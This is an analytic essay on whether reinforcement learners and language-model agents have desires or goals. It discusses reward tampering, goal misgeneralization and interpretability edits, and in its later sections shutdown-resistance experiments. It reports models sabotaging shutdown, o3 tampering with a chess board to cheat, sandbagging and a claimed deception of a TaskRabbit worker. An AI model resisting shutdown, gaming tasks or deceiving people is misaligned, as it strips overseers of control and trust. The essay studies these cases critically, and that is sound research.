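Schroeder begins with three facts about desires: they move us to act, they make us pleased or displeased, and their objects reward us. He argues that in the human brain one system, which releases dopamine, produces the learning signal and also influences both action and pleasure. People with Parkinson's disease, for example, lose many of their dopamine neurons and find it hard to start moving even when they want to. We identify water with H₂O because H₂O explains why water is clear and quenches thirst. Schroeder thinks we should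 likewise identify desire with whatever explains its effects, and he takes this to be the representation of something as a reward.

On this theory, a mouse that can taste sugar probably desires sweetness. The desire belongs to the mouse, not to its amygdala or brainstem, so Schroeder need not disagree with Byrnes about agents. He does need to distinguish r from V, because after training the tone also produces a positive error. If a positive error were enough for desire, the mouse would desire the tone for its own sake. Schroeder can say that only things that contribute to r count. The sweet-blind mouse is a harder case. Glucose in its gut rewards it, but if the mouse neither perceives the glucose nor thinks about it, Schroeder has to say the mouse does not desire what it has learned to work for.

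One objection is that reward learning may just be how evolution happened to build creatures with desires. An animal whose brain was fixed at birth could not learn from reward, but it might still search for its young when they were lost, be distressed until it found them, and try a new route if the first was blocked. It would be strange to deny that this animal wanted to find its young. Schroeder can reply that our word "desire" names whatever causes these effects in us, so the animal would not have desires if something else caused them, just as a substance that looked and tasted like water would not be water if it had a different chemical structure. This reply works only if desire is more like water than like vision, which octopuses and humans share even though their eyes have different structures.

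Schroeder's argument also relies on neuroscience that is not settled. Berridge and Robinson found that rats with very little dopamine left could still learn to dislike a taste they had liked, and they connect dopamine with "wanting" more than with learning. If they are right, the system Schroeder relies on might explain why we pursue things but not how we learn. His hypothesis about how desires work in mammals is plausible, but it gives us little reason to deny that the animal with the fixed brain has desires.

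### Simple learners and welfare

Schroeder's theory may also imply that very simple programs have desires. A program that learns to reach one square on a 25-square grid needs a table of 25 values, a rule for choosing moves, a reward for reaching that square and the two equations for δ and V. It also records which square it is on. This record could be wrong if a sensor failed, and it helps to produce the learning signal. If the record counts as a representation, the program seems to desire to be on the rewarded square. Ramsey would probably say that the record is only a relay.

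On this theory, whether a network has desires also depends on what we count as part of it. In much AI training, separate code calculates the reward, so the network represents something as a reward only if we include that code. Engineers also usually stop changing a network once they have trained it. Taken literally, Schroeder's theory then implies that a network that learned by reward loses its desires when training ends, even though its behavior stays the same. He might answer that the network keeps the capacity to learn, as people keep their desires while asleep, but many deployed systems would never use that capacity unless an engineer restarted the training.

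These questions matter ethically to people who hold a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, which says that someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. Anyone who combines that theory with Schroeder's, and accepts that the grid program represents its square, has to say that things can go well or badly for the program. On that view, a student who ran a million copies of it overnight would have benefited every copy, or harmed every copy if she had put the reward out of reach.

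Some writers accept a version of this. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik argues that present-day reinforcement learners have very small but nonzero moral importance, though he relies more on the possibility that they are slightly sentient than on a theory of desire. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that many leading theories of mental states and of welfare together imply that some existing AI systems have welfare. They focus on agents built from language models, whose states are much more complex than a table of 25 numbers.

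Others would conclude from the million beneficiaries that one of the premises is false. They could say that satisfying a desire is good for someone only if the desire is felt, or they could reject Schroeder's account of desire. Rejecting his account seems better supported, because his argument is about what explains action and pleasure in humans, and the grid program has no pleasure to explain. The combined view gives an uncertain answer even for a mouse, because sweetener benefits the mouse if it desires sweetness but only misleads it if it desires nourishment.

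### Turner's claim about reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained by reward need not want reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he criticises the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces a system whose goal is to get as much reward as possible. He thinks reward is better understood as something that changes the system. A simple training rule shows what he means:

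new θ = θ + αR ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) is the probability that its policy gives to the action it took, and R is the reward that followed. The last term is the direction of change that would make the same action more likely next time. If R is 1, training moves the network in that direction, and if R is 0, it changes nothing. R appears in the rule that changes the policy, but the policy itself need not represent R or use it to choose an action. A robot that got rewards for putting away rubbish might come to pursue clean floors, or something that merely accompanied the reward, as some game-playing networks have done.

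Similarly, most people who have never taken heroin know that it would be intensely rewarding, but this doesn't make them seek it. They decide whether to take it based on their present goals, which include not becoming addicts. Turner expects a capable AI system to treat its own reward signal in much the same way, unless earlier training had rewarded it for interfering with the signal.

Critics point out that Turner's argument applies best to "model-free" systems, which learn what to do without predicting the consequences of their actions. Other systems are designed to choose plans by predicted reward: they estimate how much each plan will bring and pick the one with the highest total. Turner did not claim otherwise, but this exception may be large. People disagree about whether language models trained with rewards count as model-free, since a network can learn to predict consequences without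 being designed to.

Ajeya Cotra raised a different objection in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), an essay on how training might lead to an AI takeover. Human raters make mistakes, and a system that aimed at reward could exploit every one. It would then score higher than a system that sincerely tried to be helpful, and training favours whatever scores higher. Turner's account suggests the reply that training can only strengthen behaviour the system produces, so a system that never tries to exploit a mistake will not get rewards for doing so. This reply is weaker the more widely the system explores during training, and a system that understands how people train it may think of the strategy by itself.

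Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne describe how a planner might come to aim at the signal in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is the number the camera sees. It could test them by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises, it has learned that controlling the camera's view is enough. This argument assumes the agent already plans to maximise reward and only has to find out what the reward is, so it doesn't refute Turner's claim about systems that have no such plan.

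In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into their own brains. The rats had to feel the current before the lever attracted them, as Turner's account predicts, so their behavior need not mean that animals want the reward signal itself. A rat can't learn in advance what the electrode does, but an AI system might read a description of its own reward code. If it already chose plans by their predicted reward, it could then have a reason to trigger that reward directly the first time it had the chance.

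## Game-playing networks that chase a target

Turner argues that a system trained by reward need not want the reward. If so, we need another way to find out what it wants. In a simple video game, a researcher can move whatever the network seems to be after and see whether the network follows. In two of the experiments below, researchers also changed a network's internal states while it played.

### The runner that missed the coin

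In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which researchers still use as a standard example, describes small networks trained to play it. A network got a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. It was trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

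The trained network reliably reached the coin until the researchers moved the coin to random places. The network still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them for something its trainers did not intend.

During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour. The code gives a reward only for coins, but running right had earned that reward in every level, so training strengthened that behaviour too. Fodor raised the same difficulty about frogs that snap at flies. Unlike biologists, engineers can change part of the history that produced a behaviour and rerun it. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels,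 the networks missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports a repeat of the experiment in which a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them wherever they were.

Even the original network may not have ignored coins completely. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a runner would miss the coin if it only ever touched it by accident, and their network missed it somewhat less often.

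The network might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than trying to go right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, and the network ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training also used a second part, called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, like V in the prediction-error equation. The critic's estimate was highest when the runner was just in front of the wall, and it did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. From the same rewards, the part that chose the moves had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned much about coins.

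Another game in the same experiments had keys and chests. The network was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. Unlike Arghal and colleagues' language model, this network had no prompt that might have led it to misjudge the task, so an attraction to keys explains its behaviour better.

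### Moving the cheese inside a network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in or near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of these networks. It had 3.5 million adjustable numbers, which was small even then, and it chose each move from the current picture of the maze, with no memory of earlier pictures.

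When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at some square, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice was not just random. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. The network was therefore more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than to cheese the same number of steps away but further off on the screen.

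About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. By looking at these, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in those channels with values from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect movement mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

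Next, the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in a single channel, to a high value. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured how well this worked by averaging the probabilities that the network gave to each step on the direct path to the chosen square, using the geometric mean so that long paths did not score worse just for being long. In mazes 13 squares across, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position. The network was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top right.

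Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. The channels do stand for a place, can misrepresent it, and help steer the network there. But they may represent only the present fact "there is cheese here" rather than "I will reach the cheese". In that case, the high number worked like a fake piece of cheese, much as light on the sweet cells of Jin and colleagues' mice made plain water act like something sweet.

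Another of their experiments fits that reading. They recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese in the maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activity made it much less likely to head for the cheese, and often had the same effect as preventing it from seeing the cheese. Outcome devaluation is different, because a rat that has gone off sugar still knows where the lever is and what it delivers. If the vector controlled the strength of a desire, we would also expect adding it to make the network more likely to head for the cheese, but it did not.

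### Reading and changing a plan

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, provides better evidence of guidance. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the puzzle can't be solved. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free network that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. They asked whether it had nevertheless learned to predict the consequences of its actions, a possibility that Turner's critics had raised.

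Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and chooses what to do partly on that basis. They guessed that, for each square, this network might represent whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction, and likewise for its own steps. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes, each a simple weighted sum of those 32 numbers, to predict one of five answers: up, down, left, right or never. On new games, these probes did far better than probes given only the board. The network's internal states therefore contained information about its future moves that a probe of this kind could not get from the board.

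When the researchers drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew as the network computed, some forwards from a box and some backwards from a target, with several growing at once. In some examples, a route first went through a gap that would not work, then changed to a longer way round. In others, the network swapped the targets of two boxes. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker than the other evidence because the researchers picked them out by eye. A measurement also supports them. The network does three rounds of computation per move, and when the researchers made it stand still for the first five moves, the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

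To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In one set of puzzles the network chose where to walk, and in the other it chose where to push a box. Each set had 200 puzzles (25 originals, plus rotated and mirrored copies), and an edit counted as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route.

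| Layer edited | Long walk, probe's pattern | Long walk, random pattern | Long push, probe's pattern | Long push, random pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked because any large disturbance can push a network off its usual route, but their success varied widely from pattern to pattern. The probes' patterns did better in every case. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the edit also changed the arrows on squares they had not edited, so the network seems to have made a new plan and then followed it.

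This network is much like the man who finds the shop shut and tries the petrol station. An arrow represents a future push, it can be wrong, and changing it changes how the network gets the box to the target. I expect most people who use "wants" in the guidance sense would accept that this network wants the boxes on the targets.

The arrows show where the boxes will go, but not what makes one plan better than another. If every target in training had also been next to a wall, a network trying to get boxes to walls might have produced the same arrows.

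### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

Most systems are harder to examine than these, so researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's intentional stance. It starts with a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it would be for a system with a certain goal. The measure is how much better someone could predict the system's actions by assuming that goal than by treating all actions as equally likely.

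Because a system can pursue a goal clumsily, the prediction has to allow for different levels of skill. For a single decision, it takes this form:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(s, b))

U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises, the best action becomes more and more likely. This formula makes the fewest assumptions about a system that achieves a given level of success. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the real behaviour best:

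MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. For a series of decisions, MEG adds up the scores, and the predicted policy takes later rewards into account.

Suppose that a game character can move in four directions and takes the one that leads to its supposed goal 90% of the time. Give that direction a utility of 1 and the others 0. The best β is about 3.3, which makes the predicted probabilities 0.9 for the goal direction and 0.033 for each of the others. Using natural logarithms, the calculation is

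0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.033 = −0.435

log(1/4) = −1.386

MEG = −0.435 + 1.386 ≈ 0.95

The score is in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm. A character that always took the goal direction would score log 4, or 1.39, and one that moved at random would score 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that can go left or right heads for the cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69.

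Under this definition, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the maximum score for having cheese as its goal, because β can be negative. Perfect behaviour can also score lower when the goal is easier to reach. In one test, a character had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success was weaker evidence that the character was aiming at the goal. A system can't score above zero for something it has no influence over. If someone cut the wire between a thermostat and its boiler, the switch would still click at the same temperatures, but the thermostat would score zero for warming the room.

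A thermostat with its wire intact has two actions, boiler on and boiler off, so it can score at most log 2, or 0.69, per decision. An idealised one that turned the boiler on whenever the room was below 68°F and off whenever it was above would get the full 0.69. Bennett's thermostat switches on at 66 and off at 70. Suppose that it makes one decision a minute, that the room takes 20 minutes to warm from 66 to 70 and 20 to cool down again, and that we judge each decision only by the minute that follows. The score then depends heavily on the goal we try:

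| Supposed goal | How well it predicts the switch | Score per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring the room closer to 68 | Right about half the time | About 0 |
| Keep the room between 66 and 70 | Right at the two limits, no help in between | 0.03 |
| Keep it between 66 and 70 and switch as rarely as possible | Always right | 0.69 |

The goal most people would name, keeping the room at 68 degrees, does worst, while the one that does best restates the rule "on at 66, off at 70" as a desire.

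### Finding a goal for anything

Any system with a fixed policy can be described as maximising a utility function. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever action the system performs in each situation, and 0 to all the others, the system maximises that function perfectly. A broken machine that pressed its buttons in a meaningless order would "want" to press them in that order. So if we allow every possible utility function, we learn nothing from finding one that fits.

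MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by limiting what the goal can be about. If we consider only goals about the temperature of the room, we can't credit the thermostat with a wish to leave its switch alone. Similarly, they think it would not be very informative to score a language model for goals about the text it produces, because the text is its action. The drawback is that a system will look aimless if it is pursuing something we did not think to include. MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complicated utility functions as another remedy.

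Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the goal compete with a description that doesn't mention goals. They call a system an agent if we describe it by what it optimises and a device if we describe it directly by which input produces which output. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. For a path τ, the two quantities to compare are

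p(τ | agent) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R)

p(τ | device) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d)

R stands for a possible goal and d for a possible device. Each hypothesis must divide its probability among all the goals or devices it allows, so a goal invented to fit one odd path gets only a small share, and adding more such goals leaves less for the rest.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on simulated paths in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were the squares a character could reach, and the possible devices were tables that assigned a move to each kind of square that could be directly ahead. In one set of paths, the character kept going to where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. These paths were about eight million times more probable under the agent description than under the device description, so the method classed the character as an agent, although it was going to the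 wrong place. Another character had memorised a single route and wandered at random whenever it started somewhere else. The method gave it only a 7% chance of being an agent.

The comparison fits Bennett's view of the thermostat, because describing it as a device that switches at 66 and 70 predicts everything it does and is at least as simple as any equally predictive description of it as having a goal. But the answer depends on which goals and devices we include and how likely we think each one is beforehand. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible starting probabilities for goals is hard and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in large environments.

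*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead counts a system as an agent, roughly, if it would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. If someone connected a thermostat to an air conditioner, so that closing the switch cooled the room, the thermostat would still close its switch at 66 and make the room colder and colder. It therefore fails the test, however well a goal predicted its behaviour before the rewiring. Heyes and Dickinson's test with the pigeon relied on the same idea.

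The test is harder to apply to a trained network. If someone swapped the left and right buttons in CoinRun, a network that had finished training would presumably press the old button and run the wrong way, but it would learn the new arrangement if training continued. So whether the system adapts depends on whether we count the training process as part of it, a question that Schroeder's theory of desire also raised. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to label certain variables in the model as mechanisms, and that the same mouse counts as an agent with those labels but not without them.

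### Whether any of these measures is objective

Partly because of such problems, Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any measure of goal-directedness is objective. They point out that it is hard to say exactly what a mouse wants, and that a low score can mean either that the mouse has no goal or that it has no opportunity to pursue one. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that is desperate for cheese and one that doesn't care both score zero. They also argue that the usual models fail when there are several agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do, and the calculation grows exponentially.

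Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to predict a network's task from its raw weights. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because many different arrangements of weights can produce the same behaviour. The result shows that one method won't work across many unfamiliar networks, but it is weak evidence against studying a single network closely. Bush and colleagues studied their network's activity while it played, rather than its raw weights, and then changed that activity to check their interpretation.

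Rajcic and Søgaard seem right that a score describes only the fit between a model and a system, but that fit can still be a matter of fact. Two researchers who agree on which situations, actions and goals to consider will calculate the same score, even if they disagree about what the system really wants. The thermostat has three scores in the table because each is based on a different set of these choices. Similarly, a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion. But physicists have a rule for converting one speed into the other, while nobody has a rule for deciding which goals to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

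### Why the description works

An agreed score would still leave out what matters most for safety, as Shah explained in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a forum post about Dennett. People who argue that AI could cause human extinction predict that a system will do something it has never done before, usually because they expect it to pursue the wrong goal. But if having a goal just means that we can reliably predict the system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, those predictions have so far succeeded only in situations that did not involve human extinction. Shah objected that we therefore need to know why the stance works before we can expect it to work in a situation that does.

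The same objection applies to reassuring predictions. Someone who assumed that the CoinRun network wanted coins would have predicted its behaviour correctly throughout training and wrongly once the coin moved. Measuring MEG during training would not have revealed the mistake, because the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching that end would have had the same score. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the situations in which someone applies it.

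jbkjr replied that we can require a description in terms of goals to predict new situations as well as old ones. To find such a description, we would need to make assumptions about how the system works inside, but these would add to the intentional stance and not replace it. Shah agreed. They therefore both think that a good record of prediction is not enough, and that the case for expecting a goal to persist has to come from somewhere else, such as the system's mechanism or the kinds of solution that its training tends to favour.

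The Sokoban network suggests how knowing a mechanism can help predict what a network will do in new situations. Bush and colleagues also tested it on puzzles unlike any in its training, including some with extra boxes and targets and some in which walls appeared or vanished during play. In their examples, the arrows still formed plans, and the plans changed to suit the new walls. An observer could therefore see where the network was about to push a box even in these puzzles. This prediction doesn't assume that the new puzzle resembles the old ones, because it relies on a state that helps cause the push. The evidence covers only one game, though, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether networks in general learn to plan this way.

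*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions more widely to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores a goal and keeps it stable. The CoinRun critic shows why researchers should intervene on a network and not just inspect it. The critic's estimates were easy to read from inside the network and were highest in front of the wall. Anyone who took them for the runner's goal would have wrongly expected the runner to stop there.

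## Language-model agents and claims about what they wanted

A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when a program repeatedly carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results, until it finishes a task. Researchers can tell such an agent in plain words what to do, and many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The instructions and reasoning may offer clues about what an agent wants that were not available for the CoinRun network, but one sentence in the instructions can change an agent's behaviour completely, and its written reasoning may leave out what led to an action.

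### A dispute about shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some language models had interfered with an attempt to shut them down. The models were working through a series of maths problems when they received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance that such a message might appear and that it should comply.

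o3 may have wanted to survive, or it may have been trying to finish the maths problems, which it couldn't do once the machine was off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to distinguish these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, mainly using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their agent had to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", then submit all its answers. At the third request, it learned that the next one would shut it down, so obeying the instruction to keep requesting problems would prevent it from ever submitting its answers.

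They counted an agent as complying only if its next step was to request another problem. An agent that looked through some files and then let the shutdown happen would fail this test but pass Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as failure. Many of Gemini's failures were attempts to submit its answers early or save its work.

| What the researchers told the agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied (1,000 episodes) | o3 and o4-mini complied (500 episodes) |
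| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% | Not reported |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% | Not reported |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes after you submit your answers | 100% | 100% |

No failures in 1,000 episodes means, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate for that exact wording is below about 3 in 1,000. The rate could be higher for other wordings, as Google DeepMind acknowledges.

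The instruction about priority also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. Before that, Gemini had sometimes issued no command, apparently treating doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from telling the agent how to comply rather than what mattered most.

A commenter on the write-up objected that the earlier instruction was hardly ambiguous. If you're given a maths quiz and told to let anyone who asks take your pen, you don't hide the pen. A member of the team answered that an escape room was a better comparison. If you find the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, you might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

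Gemini's written reasoning gives this answer some support. It included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the episodes in which Gemini didn't comply and had no advance warning, and in 89% of those in which it didn't comply despite a warning. But the team gives no matching figure for episodes in which Gemini complied. If the speculation was just as common in those episodes, it doesn't explain the failures to comply.

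### Separating survival from finishing the task

A result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows why resistance to shutdown is weak evidence of a wish to survive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case someone will press it with probability g, or it can interfere and lower that probability to f. Thornley's proof concerns preferences, but a simplified version uses numbers. Let U be the value to the agent of what happens if it stays on, and P the value of what happens if it doesn't. Then

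value of interfering − value of leaving the button alone = (g − f)(U − P).

This is positive whenever U is greater than P, whatever the reason. An agent that cares only about maths will interfere if staying on lets it finish the maths.

We can extend this to the shutdown tests. Split U − P into t, the value of finishing the task, and s, the value of surviving for its own sake. Let c be the weight the agent gives to an instruction to accept shutdown. If interfering is sure to work and the shutdown is otherwise certain, the agent interferes when

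t + s > c.

Suppose that t is 5, s is 1 and c is 3. The agent interferes during the task because t + s is 6, which is more than c. Once it has submitted its answers, t falls to 0 and it complies, because 1 is less than 3. If a clearer instruction raises c to 10, it complies during the task as well. Google DeepMind found this pattern, but an agent with no interest in survival, for which s is 0, would behave the same way. If s were 4, the agent would resist even after finishing, because 4 is more than 3.

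The last row of the table is therefore the most informative result. The agents complied once shutdown no longer kept them from finishing the task, so a strong desire to survive can't explain why they resisted earlier. The threat to wipe and replace the model came with the clearest instruction to comply, so it could have revealed only a desire strong enough to outweigh that instruction. In a more sensitive test, researchers would wait until the agent had finished, mention that its replacement was about to begin, and give no instruction about the replacement.

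Removing the task resembles outcome devaluation, in which Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less once the pellets had lost their value. The agents likewise stopped resisting when they no longer had a use for staying on. This is some evidence that a represented outcome, submitting the answers, was steering their behavior. The evidence is indirect because the researchers changed the text the models read but didn't examine their internal states.

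### Palisade's reply

Palisade agreed with more of this than the public argument suggested. A member of the group replied that it had never claimed to find a general will to survive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explained much of the resistance. But Palisade disputed that clear instructions solve the problem, because not every model it tested stopped resisting when told that shutdown "takes precedence over all other instructions".

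Thorstad gives figures from Palisade's later paper (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026), which covered thirteen models. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. This fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction should take priority over all others.

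Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in Google DeepMind's setting than Google DeepMind's own wording did. Google DeepMind took this as further evidence that the models are sensitive to how people instruct them. That seems right, but it is not entirely reassuring, because someone who wants to switch off an agent needs ordinary wording to work and may not have time to try several versions.

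Palisade's representative also argued that, with so many possible prompts, a determined researcher can probably find one that removes a given behaviour, and often one that produces it. How hard someone searched is therefore part of the evidence. Palisade said it found the original result on roughly its second attempt.

People still disagree about how worrying task-driven resistance is. People who study AI risk have long argued that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all resist shutdown. They call this instrumental convergence. One commenter thought that the models had followed this reasoning and had merely given explicit instructions more weight. On this view, adding a sentence about shutdown fixes one case and leaves countless others. The Google DeepMind team member was much less worried about goals that an agent takes from its instructions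 than about goals that it carries from one conversation to the next, because people can change the first kind by changing the instructions.

The commenter and the team member agreed that telling the agent to obey the user's intent would probably not stop the resistance. The commenter thought the instruction would have to name the unwanted behaviour explicitly, and the team member thought the user's intent would be unclear to the agent in such a strange situation. Another commenter proposed training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt, then putting that goal in conflict with shutdown. The team member expected more resistance in that case. This experiment would be a good test of how far clear instructions can control a goal that came from training.

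Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophes. Palisade's study used one task, involved no serious harm, and found persistent resistance mostly in one model. He also points out that a preference can depend on whether anyone has objected. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A model could similarly tend to keep running but stop when asked. Thornley's proof doesn't cover every such agent, because it assumes that the agent cares about interfering only for its results.

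### The comparison with talking apes

The argument over whether such tests show anything about what models want widened in 2025. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on "scheming", which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The paper, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

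The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine signs to say something new. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show the same in a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded Nim's exchanges with the trainers and counted what Nim signed, he found that the trainers had been giving unconscious cues, and that Nim's longest utterance, sixteen signs about wanting an orange, was mostly repetition. Nim might simply have learned that signing rapidly brought food sooner.

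This undermined the claim that Nim was using grammar to ask for the orange, because it offered a more mundane explanation that the original researchers had never tested. It didn't cast doubt on whether he wanted the orange, which he plainly did.

Summerfield and colleagues find four weaknesses in research on AI scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that attributes more to the models than the results support. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and had operated the website because the model couldn't.

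Summerfield and colleagues give a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as an example of a missing control. Researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This fits the much less alarming hypothesis that models tend to follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which they accept as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they could just have been bad moves.

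Summerfield and colleagues make a similar objection to the shutdown tests. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other, nobody will conclude that it is dangerous. The researchers argue that a model told both to finish its problems and to shut down may be wavering between instructions in the same way, and that only the story makes this sound alarming.

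The comparison is useful, but it doesn't explain all the later results. If the models were simply wavering, we would not expect o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 to favour the task in about nine runs out of ten. The comparison also leaves out the difference in possible harm. Choosing the wrong dessert means a customer gets the wrong order, but an agent that keeps running may do damage even if it was only confused. Google DeepMind accepts this, calling the behaviour a risk of accidents but denying that it is strong evidence of an agent pursuing its own ends.

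One clear violation is enough to refute a company's claim that its model always follows a published set of rules, and no control group is necessary, as some critics of *Lessons from a Chimp* would point out. But the violation shows only what the model can do. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One wrong call isn't enough to show that the player is cheating, because we also need to know whether the wrong calls consistently favor the player.

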